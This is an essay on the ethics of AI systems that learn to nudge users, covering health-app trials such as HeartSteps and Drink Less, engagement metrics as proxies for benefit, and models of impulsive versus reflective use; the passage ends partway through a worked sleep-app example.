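# Nudging by AI systems and the ethics of optimising for engagement

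## How AI systems nudge people

Many apps and websites use machine learning to decide which reminder, recommendation or reply each person gets, and when. The software records how people responded to earlier messages and uses this to choose the next one. These methods are common in marketing and social media, and health researchers have more recently adopted them to encourage exercise, low-salt diets and less drinking. The ethical debate concerns what the software learns to do and for whose benefit.

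Suppose that at 11 p.m. a user of an app for people who want to drink less has not opened it since the morning. The software can send nothing, or it can send "Log today's drinks" or "Your 12-day streak ends at midnight". The user may be asleep, in a bar, or at home and already irritated by two earlier messages. The software has a few facts about her, a log of what she and others did after similar messages, and a score that its developers want to raise.

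*BFTS* (2026), a paper on a new learning algorithm, draws on a 30-day study of *Drink Less*, an app for adults at risk of hazardous drinking. At 8 p.m. each evening, each of the 349 participants had a 40% chance of receiving no message, a 30% chance of a standard message and a 30% chance of one from a varied bank. An evening counted as a success if the participant opened the app before 9 p.m., whether or not they drank that evening.

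### Nudges and their neighbours

This sense of the word "nudge" comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who published *Nudge* in 2008. Mills (2022) quotes their definition in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*: a nudge is "any aspect of choice architecture that alters people's behaviour in a predictable way" without removing any options or changing economic incentives much. A nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid".

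Choice architecture is the setting in which someone chooses: the order of a menu, the option that applies if nobody ticks a box, the wording and hour of a message. Sunstein (2016), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, argues that nobody can do without it, because every shop and every website has some layout and the layout affects what people pick. The same goes for the drinking app, which needs some policy on messages even if the policy is never to send any. Small features of the setting can matter a good deal. Gambling sites let customers cap their own deposits, and their drop-down menus suggested caps as high as £100,000 a month. When the Behavioural Insights Team, originally a British government unit, tried an empty box instead, the average cap fell by 40%, as Newall (2022) reports in *What is sludge?*

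Sunstein lists reminders, warnings, default rules and satellite navigation as nudges. Taxes, subsidies and fines are not nudges because they change what an option costs, and bans are not because they remove the option. The drinking app would be using an incentive if it paid its user £5 for a sober week, and something close to a command if it locked her phone until she logged her drinks.

The line between nudging and informing is less settled. Sunstein counts the disclosure of facts as a nudge and holds that some nudges work simply because they inform people. *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy* (Tor, 2026) reserves the term for measures that work mainly through behavioural processes, which excludes traditional disclosure. The disagreement probably matters little for the messages at issue here. "You logged four drinks yesterday" is information, but sending it to this user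 at 11 p.m. because similar users then opened the app looks like a nudge under either definition.

Sludge is deliberate friction between people and what they want, such as requiring a phone call to cancel a subscription that took a minute to start online. Thaler (2018), in *Nudge, not sludge*, described it as "nudging for evil", and he told Quartz, for its article *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, that its two defining features are "friction and bad intentions". Sunstein, however, applies the term to any friction, including helpful friction that slows down an impulsive act, while Newall would extend it to every technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgment. Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, distinguish sludge, which makes good decisions harder, from "dark nudging", which makes bad ones easier, and this distinction is useful for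 apps.

A dark pattern is an interface or conversational design that steers users towards what benefits the provider at their expense. *Citizens Versus the Internet* (Kozyreva, Lewandowsky and Hertwig, 2020) describes dark patterns in its glossary as serving commercial interests by leading people to decisions they did not intend. Newall gives the example of a pre-ticked box that adds a new customer to a mailing list. Like automatic enrolment in a pension, the box works because people tend to leave defaults alone. The two differ in whether people would want the result. The technique alone therefore doesn't show whether the message about the 12-day streak is a friendly nudge or a dark pattern.

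### The learning loop

An ordinary nudge stays as its designer left it, whereas in a learned nudge a system trained on earlier responses chooses the content, timing or target. HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people with mildly raised blood pressure to be more active, is a useful example because its designers published the algorithm in *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019).

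Five times a day, at hours the user has picked, the software checks the user's location, the temperature, and the user's step counts for the past half hour and the previous day. It then either sends an activity suggestion suited to the moment or sends nothing. It always sends nothing if the sensors indicate that the user may be driving. Half an hour later, the software takes a step count from a wrist tracker and converts it into a reward, the number that a learning system is trained to maximise. Here the reward is the logarithm of the step count, so a hundred extra steps raise the reward more if the user would otherwise have sat still than if she was already out walking. Every night, the software uses the day's results to update its rule for choosing whether to send a suggestion.

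Software of this kind is usually called a contextual bandit. "Bandit" is slang for a slot machine, and the software's problem is like that of a gambler who must decide how many coins to put into the machine that has paid best so far and how many to use testing whether the others are better. "Contextual" means that the best machine may depend on circumstances such as the hour or the weather. A pure bandit maximises only the reward that follows the current message and does not account for the message's later effects.

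Health trials mostly handle the gambler's problem with Thompson sampling, which Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*. For each option, the software keeps a range of plausible values for the expected reward, which is wider when there is less data. It draws one value at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. It therefore picks an option with a long, good record nearly every time, but still occasionally tries one with a short, poor record.

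HeartSteps differs from a pure bandit in a way that bears on the ethics, because it accounts for how a suggestion sent now may reduce later rewards. An earlier study of 37 sedentary adults found that suggestions lost their effect the longer people took part, so a system that optimised only for the next half hour might send too many. Liao and colleagues therefore added a running tally called "dosage". At each decision time, the software multiplies the old tally by 0.95 and adds 1 if any suggestion has gone out since the last decision, so a message loses half its weight after 13 or 14 decision times, a little under three days. The software then draws a plausible value for the extra reward from sending now and compares it with the estimated loss of later reward at the current dosage. The chance that the first exceeds the second sets the probability of sending. If the estimated loss were zero,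 the method would be a plain bandit.

The trial had 91 users, according to *Did we personalize?* (2023). The work continues with a version for cardiac rehabilitation patients, in which the system does the equivalent of tossing a coin twice a day to decide whether to send a suggestion. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses the results to improve the starting point of the learning system for an upcoming trial.

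### What the score counts

The loop works the same way whatever the reward is. In HeartSteps the reward is close to the goal, since the app exists to get people moving and the tracker counts their steps. Other health apps cannot measure their goal so directly. LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure, sends notifications when the phone detects arrival at a grocery shop or restaurant. The researchers wanted participants to choose low-salt food, but no sensor can detect what goes into the basket, and asking people each time would have burdened them and produced unreliable answers. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore used whether the participant opens the app within 30 minutes as a proxy, a measurable substitute for the goal. They expect it to work less well late in the trial, when someone who has learned to shop for low-salt food may no longer need the app. Such rewards are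 common in this field, as *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) notes, and raising them does not by itself show that lasting health has improved.

Commercial systems mostly measure engagement, which is counted in app opens, minutes, messages or return visits. Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, judged a new notification system by daily active users (the number of people who use the app on a given day), click rate and time spent in the app per day. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that these rose by 0.181%, 1.577% and 0.148% respectively, compared with the system then in use.

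Retention is the share of users who are still using a product after a given time. *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, a newsletter post by vicki about the language app Duolingo, describes it as the percentage of people who opened the app on one day and opened it again X days later. Conversion is turning a user into a source of revenue, such as a subscriber, although companies also use the word for any action they want users to take. For example, Duolingo has released a log of 200 million practice reminders that records whether each learner "converted", meaning completed a lesson, within two hours.

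These measures can change by very different amounts in the same experiment. Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler (2026), in *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing*, followed 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app for 11 months. Software from their company, Aampe, chose the content, hour and channel of messages for 90% of these users, and the rest got the app's usual messaging. In the first four months, while marketers kept supplying new material, the number of days on which people opened the app from a notification rose by 65.3%. Days with any positive engagement rose by 2.8%, and days with a conversion by 0.3% (±0.24). A developer who looked only at notification opens would overestimate the messages' effect on overall engagement and conversions.

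### Nudging through wording alone

Companies usually establish such effects with an A/B test. They show version A to one randomly chosen group of users and version B to another, then compare a metric. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the version. A standard A/B test keeps the share of users seeing each version fixed until the end, whereas a bandit algorithm shifts users towards the better version as results arrive. A company that runs A/B tests one after another, starting each from the last winner, also learns from the results, but more slowly.

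Developers can also test a chatbot's conversation itself. A chatbot can nudge without notifications because each reply is a small piece of choice architecture, including which of the user's remarks it takes up, what it suggests and whether it ends with a question. Suppose the user in the opening example types at 11 p.m. that she ought to go to bed. The chatbot could reply "Sleep well" or "Before you go, what was the hardest part of today?" Both replies leave her free to close the app, but the question will predictably keep some people talking.

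Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe such a loop on Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company Slingshot AI. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every reply. In each cycle, AI agents analysed recent conversations and drafted up to three new prompts. After clinical review, the new prompts ran against the current one for about 48 hours. The team discarded any that did worse on checks for safety or for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own good. It then kept the remaining prompt with the largest gain in next-day retention. Zhu and colleagues chose retention over clinical questionnaires because the app logs it automatically, while questionnaires burden users and many drop out.

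Over eight cycles, the measured gains compounded to 29.4%. That figure is too high because the version that does best in a noisy test has usually also been lucky. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues put the gain at 13.2%. Only two of the eight cycles gave a clear result on their own, so the evidence rests on all eight combined. Still, rewriting the instructions alone brought noticeably more people back the next day, and users would not have been able to avoid the effect by switching off notifications.

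### Hypernudges

In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) gave an early account of how nudges of this kind differ from fixed ones, such as placing salad in front of the lasagne. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either one, but the hump slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car, while the map fits its advice to each driver and recalculates when she takes another road. Data flow in three directions. The person's own behaviour changes what she is shown next, the designer receives data to store and reuse, and trends across the whole population change the choices each individual is offered. Yeung also stresses scale, since a hump affects a car or two at a time, while one change at Facebook can reach millions of people at once.

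Mills accepts most of this but doubts that personalisation distinguishes hypernudges from other nudges. One American programme used a short script on an existing messaging system to text students about their financial aid forms, varying the messages with each student's progress. Mills sees a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, and thinks the speed of the change matters. LowSalt4Life 2 is a borderline case by that definition because the phone reacts as soon as someone walks into a shop, but the rule behind the reaction changes only after two months and again after four.

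Hypernudges look most attractive in health. Koh, Swanepoel and colleagues (2021), in *Digital health promotion*, hope that data from wearables and location tracking will give people cheap, well-timed suggestions. Capasso and Umbrello (2021), in *Responsible nudging for social good*, point out that the companies designing such nudges may have different goals from the people they nudge.

Two concepts recur in the debate. Autonomy is a person's capacity to decide and act on their own reasons and values, and paternalism is influencing or overriding a person's choice for their own good. The 11 p.m. message could violate the user's autonomy without being paternalistic. If the software sends the streak warning only because such warnings raise retention, the user's good plays no part in the decision, even if she happens to benefit. But she installed the app to drink less, and a well-timed reminder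 may be just what she wanted from it. This raises the question of when a system that learns what influences people is serving them and when it is using them.

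## The case for nudging people towards health

The usual case for nudging has three premises: people often fail to do what they intend, some choice architecture is unavoidable, and a nudge leaves every option open. Defenders of nudging conclude that an employer, a government or an app may steer people towards health. Thaler and Sunstein (2003) set out a version of this argument in *Libertarian Paternalism*, five years before *Nudge*. They call the position libertarian because it forbids no choice, and paternalistic because the planner picks the arrangement she expects to leave people better off.

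### Falling short of one's own intentions

Many economists assume that people choose what is best for them. Thaler and Sunstein think this is obviously false, and point out that 61% of Americans were overweight or obese at the time. That figure alone doesn't show that people choose badly, since someone can know the risks and still prefer the food. Their example from retirement saving is better evidence. Employees who had chosen their own investments looked at the projected incomes from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, the average of their colleagues' and the median of their colleagues'. Only 20% preferred their own to the median. Here people found fault with their own choices, so no outsider had to decide what was good for them.

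The philosopher Daniel Hausman doubts that we can, in general, tell when people's choices are flawed. In *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, he points out that calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein's standard is what people would choose if they had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower. But behavioural economists have found that people often have no stable ranking of their options, and may prefer A to B under one wording and B to A under another. The research that makes people's choices look unreliable therefore also makes it harder to say what they really want.

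A health app can justify nudging more easily than a government can, because its user has often said what she wants. The woman who installed the drinking app in the earlier example has done so, at least in general terms. But the app still has to guess how many reminders she wants, and whether her plan should still count on an evening when she has changed her mind.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

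Thaler and Sunstein describe the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. She could choose the order she thinks best for her customers, a random order, or one meant to make them as obese as possible. She has to choose one, and hardly anyone would recommend the random or malicious option. Employers face the same problem with pensions. In one study of automatic enrolment, where staff join unless they opt out, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. Making everyone tick yes or no is not neutral either, because it also raises enrolment and many employees would rather not have to decide.

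The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) replies that the fact that all sorts of accidental influences act on people does not by itself entitle anyone to influence them on purpose. In its example, Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. A rival for the job is in the same car, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse Jones.

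The example is a little loaded, because Jones harms his rival for his own gain. If he instead leaned to one side on purpose so that a frail passenger could reach the handrail, few people would object, but the help he gives, rather than the crowding, would justify the lean. Unavoidability therefore seems to support the argument less than Thaler and Sunstein suggest. It answers a critic who wants no influence at all, but a particular nudge still needs a defence based on its aim, means and results.

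Hausman and his co-author Welch go further. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes their argument that calculated shaping "imposes the will of one agent on another", even where accident would have influenced the choice just as strongly. A defender can answer that once the cafeteria director has seen how the order of the food affects people's choices, putting the desserts first is also a decision with foreseeable effects. This is true, although she could still decide on other grounds, such as keeping the queue short.

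The argument that nudging is unavoidable is weaker for notifications than for menus, because a menu must have some order, but a phone can stay silent and leave the user to do what she would have done anyway. Thaler and Sunstein recognise a similar difference when they separately discuss the planner who goes "beyond the inevitable", for example by moving the desserts to another location so that diners have to get up for them. They defend the move because some diners would welcome the help. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein similarly holds that optional nudges are "often an excellent idea", a claim about benefit that only evidence can settle.

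### Options that stay open

Thaler and Sunstein argue that even a committed libertarian should accept the cafeteria's arrangement, because nobody has to take the fruit. But how open an option is in practice depends on how much effort it takes to choose it. Thaler and Sunstein explain the power of defaults partly by inertia, since changing anything takes time and effort and people put it off. An employee who badly needs the cash now may stay in the pension plan because of the same inertia that kept others from joining. They suggest that planners who cannot measure welfare directly should favour the default from which the fewest people opt out, but by their own account, a low opt-out rate may partly reflect inertia.

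App notifications do better on this count, since a user can usually switch them off in a few seconds. But a system that learns which wording and timing make a given user most likely to comply may end up messaging her when she is least able to resist. She can still ignore any message, but she becomes less likely to as the system learns.

Even if all three premises hold, they show only that a nudge need not wrong anyone, not that it does any good. Thaler and Sunstein accept this and recommend a cost–benefit analysis wherever one is feasible. Ethicists writing about health have concentrated on autonomy instead. *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges* (Shang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reviews 23 papers, most of them conceptual. Concerns about autonomy appeared in 22, consent or transparency in four, fairness in two and unintended harm in one. The review concludes that health nudges are justifiable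 if they are open, easy to refuse, fair and proportionate, but judging whether a nudge is proportionate requires some idea of how much it achieves.

### How well nudges work at all

In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues published a meta-analysis of nudging that pooled results from more than 200 studies and about two million people. After a correction to the data, the average effect was d = 0.43, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so nudges looked fairly powerful.

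Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. Journals prefer studies that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using models that allow for the missing studies. Their estimate was d = 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.14. The pooled studies ranged from default rules to calorie labels, and their results varied a great deal, so even with an average near zero, some kinds of nudge may work well while many others do nothing.

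Also in 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem by obtaining the full trial records of two large American nudge units, including unpublished results. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the nudges raised the share of people who took the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in trials from academic journals was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse.

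The nudge units' figure is probably the most trustworthy of these for ordinary government nudges. A gain of 1.4 points, or 14,000 more people among a million recipients, is well worth having when it requires only rewording a letter. The figure is a poor guide to health apps, though, because an app can prompt the same person hundreds of times and adapt to what they are doing.

### Prompts at the right moment

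Health researchers call software of this kind a just-in-time adaptive intervention. Its designers specify when it can act, what it can do (including nothing), what information it uses and the rule for choosing an action based on that information. They also distinguish the immediate result they hope for, such as a short walk, from the long-term one, such as a healthier heart.

An ordinary trial randomises each person once, to the app or to no app. If the app group does better, the researchers still don't know which prompts helped, or when. In a micro-randomised trial, the software randomly decides whether to send a prompt each time one could be sent. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes an early trial of this kind, the HeartSteps study, which followed 37 adults for 42 days. The study randomised whether each person received an activity suggestion at up to five moments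 a day, which allowed up to 7,770 randomisations in total. The researchers compared what people did after a suggestion with what they did at similar moments without one.

In a trial by Predrag Klasnja and colleagues, suggestions to take a walk raised the step count by 24% compared with no suggestion, a gain of only 59 steps in the following half hour. Suggestions to stand up or stretch had no discernible effect on steps. The benefit of the walking suggestions was greatest at the beginning and faded over the six weeks, which is why the later algorithm keeps a tally of dosage. In DIAMANTE, a six-week study of students, motivational texts also increased daily steps before the effect diminished, according to *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the protocol for a later trial.

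Everyone in a micro-randomised trial has the app, so the comparison shows the effect of one more prompt on someone who already receives them, but not whether the 37 participants walked more over the six weeks than they would have without HeartSteps. Someone who walks at noon after a prompt may skip the walk she would otherwise have taken at five.

The REINFORCE trial, reported in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024), randomised 60 people with type 2 diabetes and raised blood sugar to receive either text messages or no messages. All of them used electronic pill bottles that recorded each opening. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error what raises its reward, chose the messages for each patient and learned from the bottle data. Over six months, adherence to medication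 was 13.6 percentage points higher with the messages. The 95% interval ran from 1.7 to 27.1, so the true benefit could be anything from slight to very large. The US National Institute on Aging funded the trial.

REINFORCE is encouraging for learned nudges because its reward was close to the goal, since a patient who opens the bottle has usually taken the pill. But the control group received no texts, so we cannot tell how much of any benefit came from the learning and how much from being texted at all. The researchers would have needed a third group that received the same messages in random order to separate the two.

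### Three studies from 2026

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the recent studies, tested Flourish, an app built around a chatbot called Sunnie. The researchers randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to either the app or a waiting list for six weeks, and asked the app group to use it at least two days a week. Users tell the app how they feel, talk briefly with Sunnie and receive a suggestion, such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. Badges and a streak counter reward them for finishing, and they can opt in to daily reminders.

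By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive emotion than those without it (d = 0.33), averaging 19.4 on a 36-point scale compared with 17.2 in the control group. They also reported slightly less loneliness and slightly more belonging, resilience, mindfulness and general flourishing. The p-values for these five differences were between 0.03 and 0.05, only just within the usual threshold for significance, and with so many outcomes tested, one or two may well be flukes. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Cachia and colleagues think this is because most of the students were not ill to begin with. That is plausible, but the clinical benefit remains unproven.

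A waiting list is a lenient comparison. Students who know they have received a well-being app may report feeling better because they expect to, as Cachia and colleagues acknowledge. The paper reports average use of 3.49 days a week, but its figures for the three fortnights imply about 2.6, and only 43% of students met the two-day minimum throughout. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and holds shares. The other three led recruitment and data collection. The paper names no funder. However, the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, which makes selective reporting easier to detect.

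The trial tested the reminders, streaks and conversations together, which is the main difficulty in using it to judge the ethics of nudging. The reminders and streaks may have kept students going, or the conversations may have helped and the streaks made no difference.

In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that coached people on physical activity over WhatsApp for six weeks, with a text reminder every 48 hours. Its three versions differed only in how much empathy they expressed, and each participant used all three in turn. The researchers recruited only people who were not regularly active and were open to doing more, so the participants had at least stated an intention to be more active.

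Li and colleagues could analyse 13 of the 33 people who started their study. Whichever version of the chatbot those 13 used, their reported daily steps rose by about 69 with each day in the study. If that trend held for six weeks, they would be walking roughly 2,900 more steps a day. This can't be fairly compared with the average increase of 735 found by an earlier review of 19 chatbot trials, because the new study had no group without a chatbot, the step counts were self-reported, and people who were making no progress had probably left. People's intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could do so grew slightly faster with the most empathetic version than with the least, but steps did not differ reliably between the three versions.

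The participants' own explanations may be more useful than the averages. Several said they felt accountable to the chatbot, and one felt "pressured to do something" because it would ask again. Another hesitated to criticise it for fear of making it angry. A coach would hope for that sense of accountability, but the fear of anger suggests that a prompt from something that seems like a person can burden people in ways that a calendar reminder does not. Four of the ten authors worked for Sony.

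*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) directly examines whether the effect of nudges fades. One group watched an AI-generated video of their own face on the body of a fitter person doing wall-sits and crunches, then did the same exercises themselves. A control group exercised without the video. The main study lasted four weeks and began with 31 people, 18 of whom had already taken part in a one-week pilot. In the pilot, a third group listened to encouragement in a clone of their own voice. This group did no better than the control group, and some participants found the recordings funny.

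Both groups in the main study improved with practice, but the video group improved more. By the final week, its gain since the first day was about 31 percentage points larger than the control group's for wall-sits and 28 points larger for crunches. Nearly all of the extra acceleration came early, and after about two weeks the video group's rate of improvement began to fall towards the control group's. By the last week the two groups were improving at roughly the same rate, so the video group kept its lead. Participants said the videos had become repetitive.

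He and colleagues suggest that participants had by then adopted the fitter self as their own standard. That would help the case for nudging, since the influence would have become part of what the person wants. The study can't establish this, because the videos continued to the end and the researchers didn't check what happened without them. The results are also fragile because only 15 people remained on the last day, all participants were paid by the week, and the researchers had formed the original groups according to physical condition. Chinese public grants, Tsinghua and Qinghai universities and a research fund linked to Lenovo supported the work.

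### From weeks to years

These studies suggest that, in the first weeks, well-timed prompts and personalised coaching can get willing people to walk a little more, take more of their pills or feel somewhat better. The evidence that learning algorithms add to these benefits is weaker. For example, Li and colleagues' chatbot used a bandit algorithm to choose its stress-relief exercises, but they did not compare its choices with fixed or random ones.

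Much less is known about what happens after that, partly because people stop using the software. He and colleagues cite a ten-month study of an activity tracker in which only 38% of participants continued beyond the first week. Findings about people who keep using an app may not hold for everyone who installs it.

Longer trials exist, but they test something narrower. HeartSteps II, which the US National Institutes of Health funded, randomises prompts for a full year, according to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*. Researchers can therefore test whether a suggestion still gets people moving in the eleventh month, but not whether a year of suggestions leaves them fitter, because the trial has no group without the app. Missing data are also a problem. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from ten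 HeartSteps II participants, selected because their records were complete enough for the model. The planned trial of motivational messages for people with vulnerable plaques in their coronary arteries will compare months 4 to 6 with months 10 to 12.

The best long-run evidence in Thaler and Sunstein's own paper comes from a different sort of nudge, a plan called Save More Tomorrow in which employees agreed in advance to put more into their pensions at each pay rise. At the first company to try it, those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 11.6% in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. They had to decide only once, and inertia then kept them saving, whereas a walking app has to overcome its user's inertia every day.

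## Engagement as a stand-in for benefit

A developer who wants an app to improve people's sleep or mood may have to wait weeks to learn whether it has, and must then get users to answer questions or wear a device. The app's log shows within seconds whether they opened it. Engagement is therefore the obvious thing to train a learning system on, and in health there is a respectable argument for doing so. But benefit can rise with use for a while and then stop doing so, and the log doesn't show when that happens.

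### Why developers measure use

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) note in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that satisfaction surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than recording what users do. The difference matters because a learning system needs thousands of results to tell a good message from a bad one.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta chose a training signal for its Meta AI chatbot. The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as good or bad, and linked to long-term satisfaction, and they chose the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Users do this for only about one message in a thousand, but Meta has so many users that the team could still collect 100,000 examples. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to stay. A rise of ten percentage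 points in the rate of hearts went with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. Because retention itself is much harder to predict from a single reply, the team used hearts as a proxy for retention, which was itself a proxy for satisfaction.

Companies also earn money from use, through adverts or subscriptions. But a charity that wasn't seeking revenue would face much the same temptation to measure engagement instead of benefit, because it is easier to count how often people open a sleep app than how often they sleep well.

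The best argument for pursuing engagement in health is that a tool can't help people who don't use it. Oakley-Girvan and Docherty (2022), in *A New Approach to Enhancing Engagement in eHealth Apps*, add that health apps start at a disadvantage. TikTok and Instagram mostly give people more of what they already want, whereas a health app asks for effort. Someone may be committed to losing weight and still want cake, or believe in a clinical trial and still not want to fill in its survey when tired. On this view, reminders and streaks only make up for that disadvantage. Both authors have ties to Medable, a vendor in this field, but their point is sound, and the high dropout from health apps supports it.

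The argument shows that some use is necessary, but not that more use is better. Patients have to take their pills to benefit from them, but it doesn't follow that they should double the dose. Oakley-Girvan and Docherty accept that counts of logins and pages miss what the user experiences. They propose a questionnaire about how engaging people find the app, which measures engagement better but doesn't measure health.

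More use is different from useful use, which leaves people better off than they would have been without it. One way to tell whether a metric tracks useful use is to imagine that the app became much better at its job. If an app for cutting down on drinking worked so well that its user stopped drinking and no longer needed it, she would stop opening it, and a metric that counts opens would record a failure. The LowSalt4Life 2 researchers expected a milder version of this late in their trial. Openings are a better metric for a pill bottle that records them, because a patient on long-term medication has to open it every day for the treatment to work.

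### An impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of when more use means more benefit. They assume the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour and not from greed. Their opening example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

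In the model, a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self looks through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. If the current item appeals to her impulsive self, she moves straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. This happens with probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to carry on.

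The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability *q*, called the content's span. Each item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The reflective self predicts roughly how the impulsive self will behave and uses that to decide whether to open the app.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as the reflective self is interested, which is 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) further items. The expected length of the session is the sum:

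items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Each item in the first phase brings a net gain of *v* − *W*, and each item in the second brings nothing and still costs *W*. The expected benefit to the reflective self is therefore:

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If this is negative, she never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. Both selves lengthen the session, but the time the impulsive self adds only makes her worse off.

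For example, if *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, each wanted item adds 1 to welfare and each unwanted item subtracts 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

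A platform that records only session length sees a rise from 5 items to 10 in the second row and from 5 to 9 in the third. Both look like successes, but welfare doubles in the second row and falls by four-fifths in the third. In the last row, the user would view 14 items if she came, so she stays away. As the content becomes more moreish, the platform sees her use climb steadily and then suddenly stop. This is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain why some heavy users delete their accounts.

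If the platform can change only moreishness, usage peaks at the point where the user is about to quit. With these numbers, that peak is ten items, five wanted and five unwanted, and her welfare is zero, the same as if the app had never existed.

Content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be better, so moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose *v* rises from 2 to 2 + 0.8*p* as the content becomes more moreish. Welfare rises at first, peaking at 6 when *p* is 0.5 and she views about six items. Her use keeps rising to between 13 and 14 items, by which point her welfare has fallen back to zero. A developer who stopped making the content more moreish early on would have helped her, but can't tell from the session data when to stop.

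Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can fail to be the best only if it is more moreish, or if it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Raghavan's plain-language summary of the paper, *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), illustrates the second case with someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video would solve her problem in a few minutes, but a series of confusing ones keeps her watching for much longer and leaves her worse off, even without any addictive pull. A support chatbot that spreads useful advice over ten messages would have the same fault.

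The same mathematics shows that engagement is a fairly safe guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such content to salad and the dangerous kind to junk food. To find out which kind it offers, a platform can ask people how satisfied they were after long and short sessions, check whether fewer people visit as sessions get longer, or insert a break. If many users leave at the break, they were probably staying on impulse.

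The model is not based on data, and two of its assumptions matter for health apps. The first is that people foresee how long they will stay. Someone who always expects to spend five minutes and spends an hour would keep returning to an app that harms her, so her welfare could fall well below zero. The second is that people decide to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a video embedded in another site can draw people in before they have made a considered choice, and push notifications seem similar. Return visits are therefore better evidence of benefit when people come unprompted.

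The second assumption is that the impulsive self only prolongs a session. In a health app, the impulsive self may well close the app halfway through the exercises, as Oakley-Girvan and Docherty's cake example suggests. Extra use could then be what the reflective self wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective self's values as the person's real ones, which not everyone accepts.

### Three choices for a sleep app

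A learned nudge raises the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose that at 10.30 p.m. a sleep app can send nothing, remind the user to start winding down, or warn her that she is about to lose her streak. The numbers are again invented.

| Choice | Extra opens per 100 sends | Change in sleep per send |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wind-down reminder | 8 | 6 minutes gained |
| Streak-loss warning | 30 | 4 minutes lost |

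The software learns to send the warning if it is rewarded for opens, and the reminder if it is rewarded for sleep. Both systems work correctly, and neither outcome requires anyone to wish the user harm.

A developer might try to balance the two measures by adding them, with each open counting as *k* minutes of sleep. For 100 sends, the reminder then scores 600 + 8*k* and the warning scores −400 + 30*k*. The warning scores higher when 22*k* exceeds 1,000, which happens when one open counts as more than about 45 minutes of sleep.

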